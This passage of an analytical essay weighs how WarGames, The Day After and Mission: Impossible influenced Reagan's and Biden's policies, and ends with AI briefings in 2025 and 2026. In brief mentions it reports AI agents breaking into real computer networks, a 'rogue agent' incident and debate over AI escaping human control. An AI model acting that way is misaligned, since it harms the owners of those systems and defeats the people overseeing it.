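| February 1984 | CIA officials learn that a new draft covers computers, which an earlier one had left out |
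| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs NSDD-145 |

According to a note attached to an early draft of the directive, the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a member of the National Security Council's staff convened the working group, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, supplied the first text. The group first met about 12 weeks after Reagan asked his question, so the question may have prompted the rewrite. The timing is the only sign of this in the note, which doesn't mention the film or the question.

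The film most plausibly influenced the decision to cover computers, since the 1977 policy was about telecommunications. But the NSA also wanted computers covered because the change gave it a larger role. Other notes from the CIA (1983) say that the agency's deputy director got computers removed from one draft, but the NSA then wrote another containing "all the things we were against in the earlier version". If Reagan had simply ordered his staff to protect computers after seeing the film, they are unlikely to have spent months arguing about whether to include them.

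Real hackers were also in the news. The subcommittee's first hearing included a young member of the 414s, a group that had broken into government and company computers. Such break-ins would have given officials a reason to act even if Reagan had not watched the film in June.

The film's most important contribution was probably to get an expert's warning to the president. Ware had advised the screenwriters and told them their plot was plausible, because some NORAD officers left a connection open so they could work from home. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer and became the directive's main author, was an old friend of Ware's. In *Dark Territory*, Kaplan calls the question "very old" to the people who would write the directive. Officials had been able to ignore it when Ware asked it, but Vessey had to answer it once Reagan asked.

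NSDD-145 put the NSA in charge of securing computers across the country, including private ones, although the agency was not allowed to spy on Americans. Congress soon passed a law overriding the directive, and Kaplan writes that the issue then disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years.

*WarGames* also influenced policy through Congress. Legislators saw clips from it at hearings on the first federal law against hacking, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018). Legislators also screened the film while developing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, according to Hackcurio, a website about hacking in popular culture. The film gave them a shared picture of a crime that few of them could have imagined in detail.

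### *The Day After* and its 80 million viewers

*The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas, is a good test of whether a film about a catastrophe can change policy through public opinion. More than 80 million Americans watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983, over 600 times the number who bought a cinema ticket for *The AI Doc*.

For *Before and after the day after*, researchers telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening ABC broadcast *The Day After*, some before the film and some after. They also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups. The film did not transform people's views on nuclear war or the arms race, and no new protest movement followed. The one surprise was that Reagan benefited, as presidents often do when the country feels threatened.

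A telephone survey taken the same night would miss opinions that changed slowly. Still, if 80 million people had wanted a different policy after watching, the White House and Congress would probably have heard from many of them. Viewers already knew that nuclear war would be terrible. They disagreed about whether more weapons or fewer would prevent it, and seeing a city burn doesn't resolve that disagreement.

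Some of Reagan's supporters were worried enough to prepare for the broadcast. In a memo held by the Reagan Library (2022), someone who had already seen the film asks permission to send an article to *The Wall Street Journal* before the film airs. The writer wanted to "gently nudge" conservatives away from complaining about its technical quality, because its impact would make such complaints look like quibbling. People who fear a film's message can therefore offer their own interpretation before the public sees it.

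Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983. In his diary, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*). Craig (2023), in *‘The Day After’*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. By contrast, Gizmodo says Reagan thought the film vindicated his tough approach to the Soviet Union.

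Reagan's private diary entry from the day of the screening is excellent evidence of how he felt, and its ending fits Gizmodo's reading better. He concluded that the country must do all it could to "have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". He could have written that and still become more willing to negotiate, but the entry doesn't record a change of policy. Craig also names the film as only one of several influences, so its effect is almost impossible to isolate.

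Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched films with the Reagans at Camp David, told MEL Magazine that the president watched them to be entertained. He flatly denies that they changed Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, saying that Reagan had formed his opinions long before. Weinberg may not want people to think that television influenced a president he worked for. But nobody has identified an occasion when Reagan asked officials to do something because of *The Day After*, comparable to his question to Vessey.

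### *Mission: Impossible* and Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. It also called for AI safety standards and labels on AI-generated content. In *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, describes watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with Biden at Camp David. The film's villain is the Entity, a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. "If he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong", Reed said, Biden "saw plenty more to worry about".

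The remark implies that Biden was already concerned. Two days later, Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity had "helped inspire" the order, a much stronger claim than Reed's.

Reed is a good witness to the screening, but he could only infer its effect on Biden. He also led the creation of the order, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, so he had an interest in showing that the president was engaged with the subject. A story about a Tom Cruise film was also an easy way to interest people in an order that set many deadlines for federal agencies.

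Work on Biden's AI executive order was well under way. Biden met civil society groups in San Francisco to discuss AI in June 2023, the month before the film reached cinemas. His cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings, and AI companies had already made voluntary safety commitments. According to aides cited in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023), Obama also helped draft the order.

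Most of the order also has little to do with a rogue AI. Boak and O'Brien attribute its attention to labelling to the fakes Biden had seen and heard, including images of himself and his dog and a voice-cloning demonstration. The film may have added some urgency. Biden's final review of the order took 70 minutes instead of the planned 30, in a week when he was also dealing with a war and a mass shooting. But months of meetings explain the long review at least as well as the film does, and the order would almost certainly have existed without the film.

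President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### One powerful viewer or millions of ordinary ones

Reagan got an answer to his question about *WarGames* within a week because he could demand one from a general, which none of the 80 million people who watched *The Day After* could do. One screening for the right person might therefore seem more useful to a campaigner with a film about AI than a national broadcast.

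A film is unlikely to change policy, though. Weinberg recalls that the Reagans showed films to their staff at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights, so they must have shown a great many over eight years. Hardly any had a visible effect on policy, and people remember *WarGames* because it is the exception. Few film-makers can reach a president through a family friend, either.

Experts could also agree on an answer to the *WarGames* question. Latham knew that outsiders could get into military systems because the NSA had long been doing the same to the Soviet Union and China. If a president asked today whether something like the Entity could really happen, advisers could confirm that AI agents have broken into real computer networks, but they would disagree about whether a system could permanently escape human control.

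David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, uses the term "the WarGames effect" for scientific advisers' attempts to use films to frighten people into action. He told MEL Magazine that the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998) reduced the "giggle factor" around asteroid impacts and led to public hearings. People who warn about AI also want to be taken seriously, and many dislike comparisons with *The Terminator*. The asteroid comparison is limited, though, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and so had something definite to show officials who took the risk seriously.

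### What officials have cited since 2025

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Because this comes from Vance himself, it is better evidence of exposure than Reed's account of Biden. But there is no sign that reading it changed policy. The administration had already chosen to speed up AI development, and that July it published a plan for winning the AI race. Someone who already wants to win could take *AI 2027*'s story of a race with China as a reason to hurry, much as Reagan took *The Day After* as a reason to keep a deterrent.

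By September 2026, legislators had real incidents to discuss. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported plans for senators from both parties to hear from Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an investigator of the Hugging Face case. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) describes a bill with prison sentences of up to 20 years, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A private briefing shares the main advantage of Reagan's screening, which is that it reaches people with power, and it also lets senators question experts. People who can cite a real break-in also have less need for a fictional example like the Entity.

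### Does fiction draw policy towards the wrong danger?

*WarGames* warns about both an outsider getting into a military computer and a military letting a computer control its missiles. Lasker says he and his co-writer meant the film as a warning to keep humans "in the loop", and that the general in charge at NORAD loved the message. Yet NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), is about spies, criminals and terrorists intercepting information, and has no rule about machines' role in launch decisions. A hacker who advised on the film told MEL Magazine that both superpowers put more humans in the loop because of it, but he offered no evidence. The film's warning about AI therefore seems to have had less effect than its warning about hackers.

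*WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into NORAD's computer, may have misled legislators about where the greatest threat to computer security came from. After holding hearings, the House Committee on Science and Technology found in *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) that the media consistently focused on hackers and other outsiders, while the greatest threat came from people with authorised access. Outsiders did become a serious threat later, but many of them worked for foreign governments. By the middle of Barack Obama's presidency, more than twenty countries had military units for cyber warfare.

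Science fiction can also make an unrealistic remedy attractive. New America reports that Reagan's 1983 speech proposing a missile shield in space took language directly from reports by a council led by the science-fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. Soviet missiles were a real danger, but the government spent billions of dollars on the shield and achieved very little. The writers influenced Reagan as advisers, not through a film, so the case is weak evidence that films change policy.

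Biden's executive order on AI went well beyond the threat in the film he had just watched, in which an AI sinks a submarine. The order also covered privacy, civil rights and workers. Labour and civil rights groups had pressed the White House to deal with existing harms, and dozens of officials had worked on the text. Fiction probably influences policy most when a leader consults few people, as Reagan did with the missile shield.
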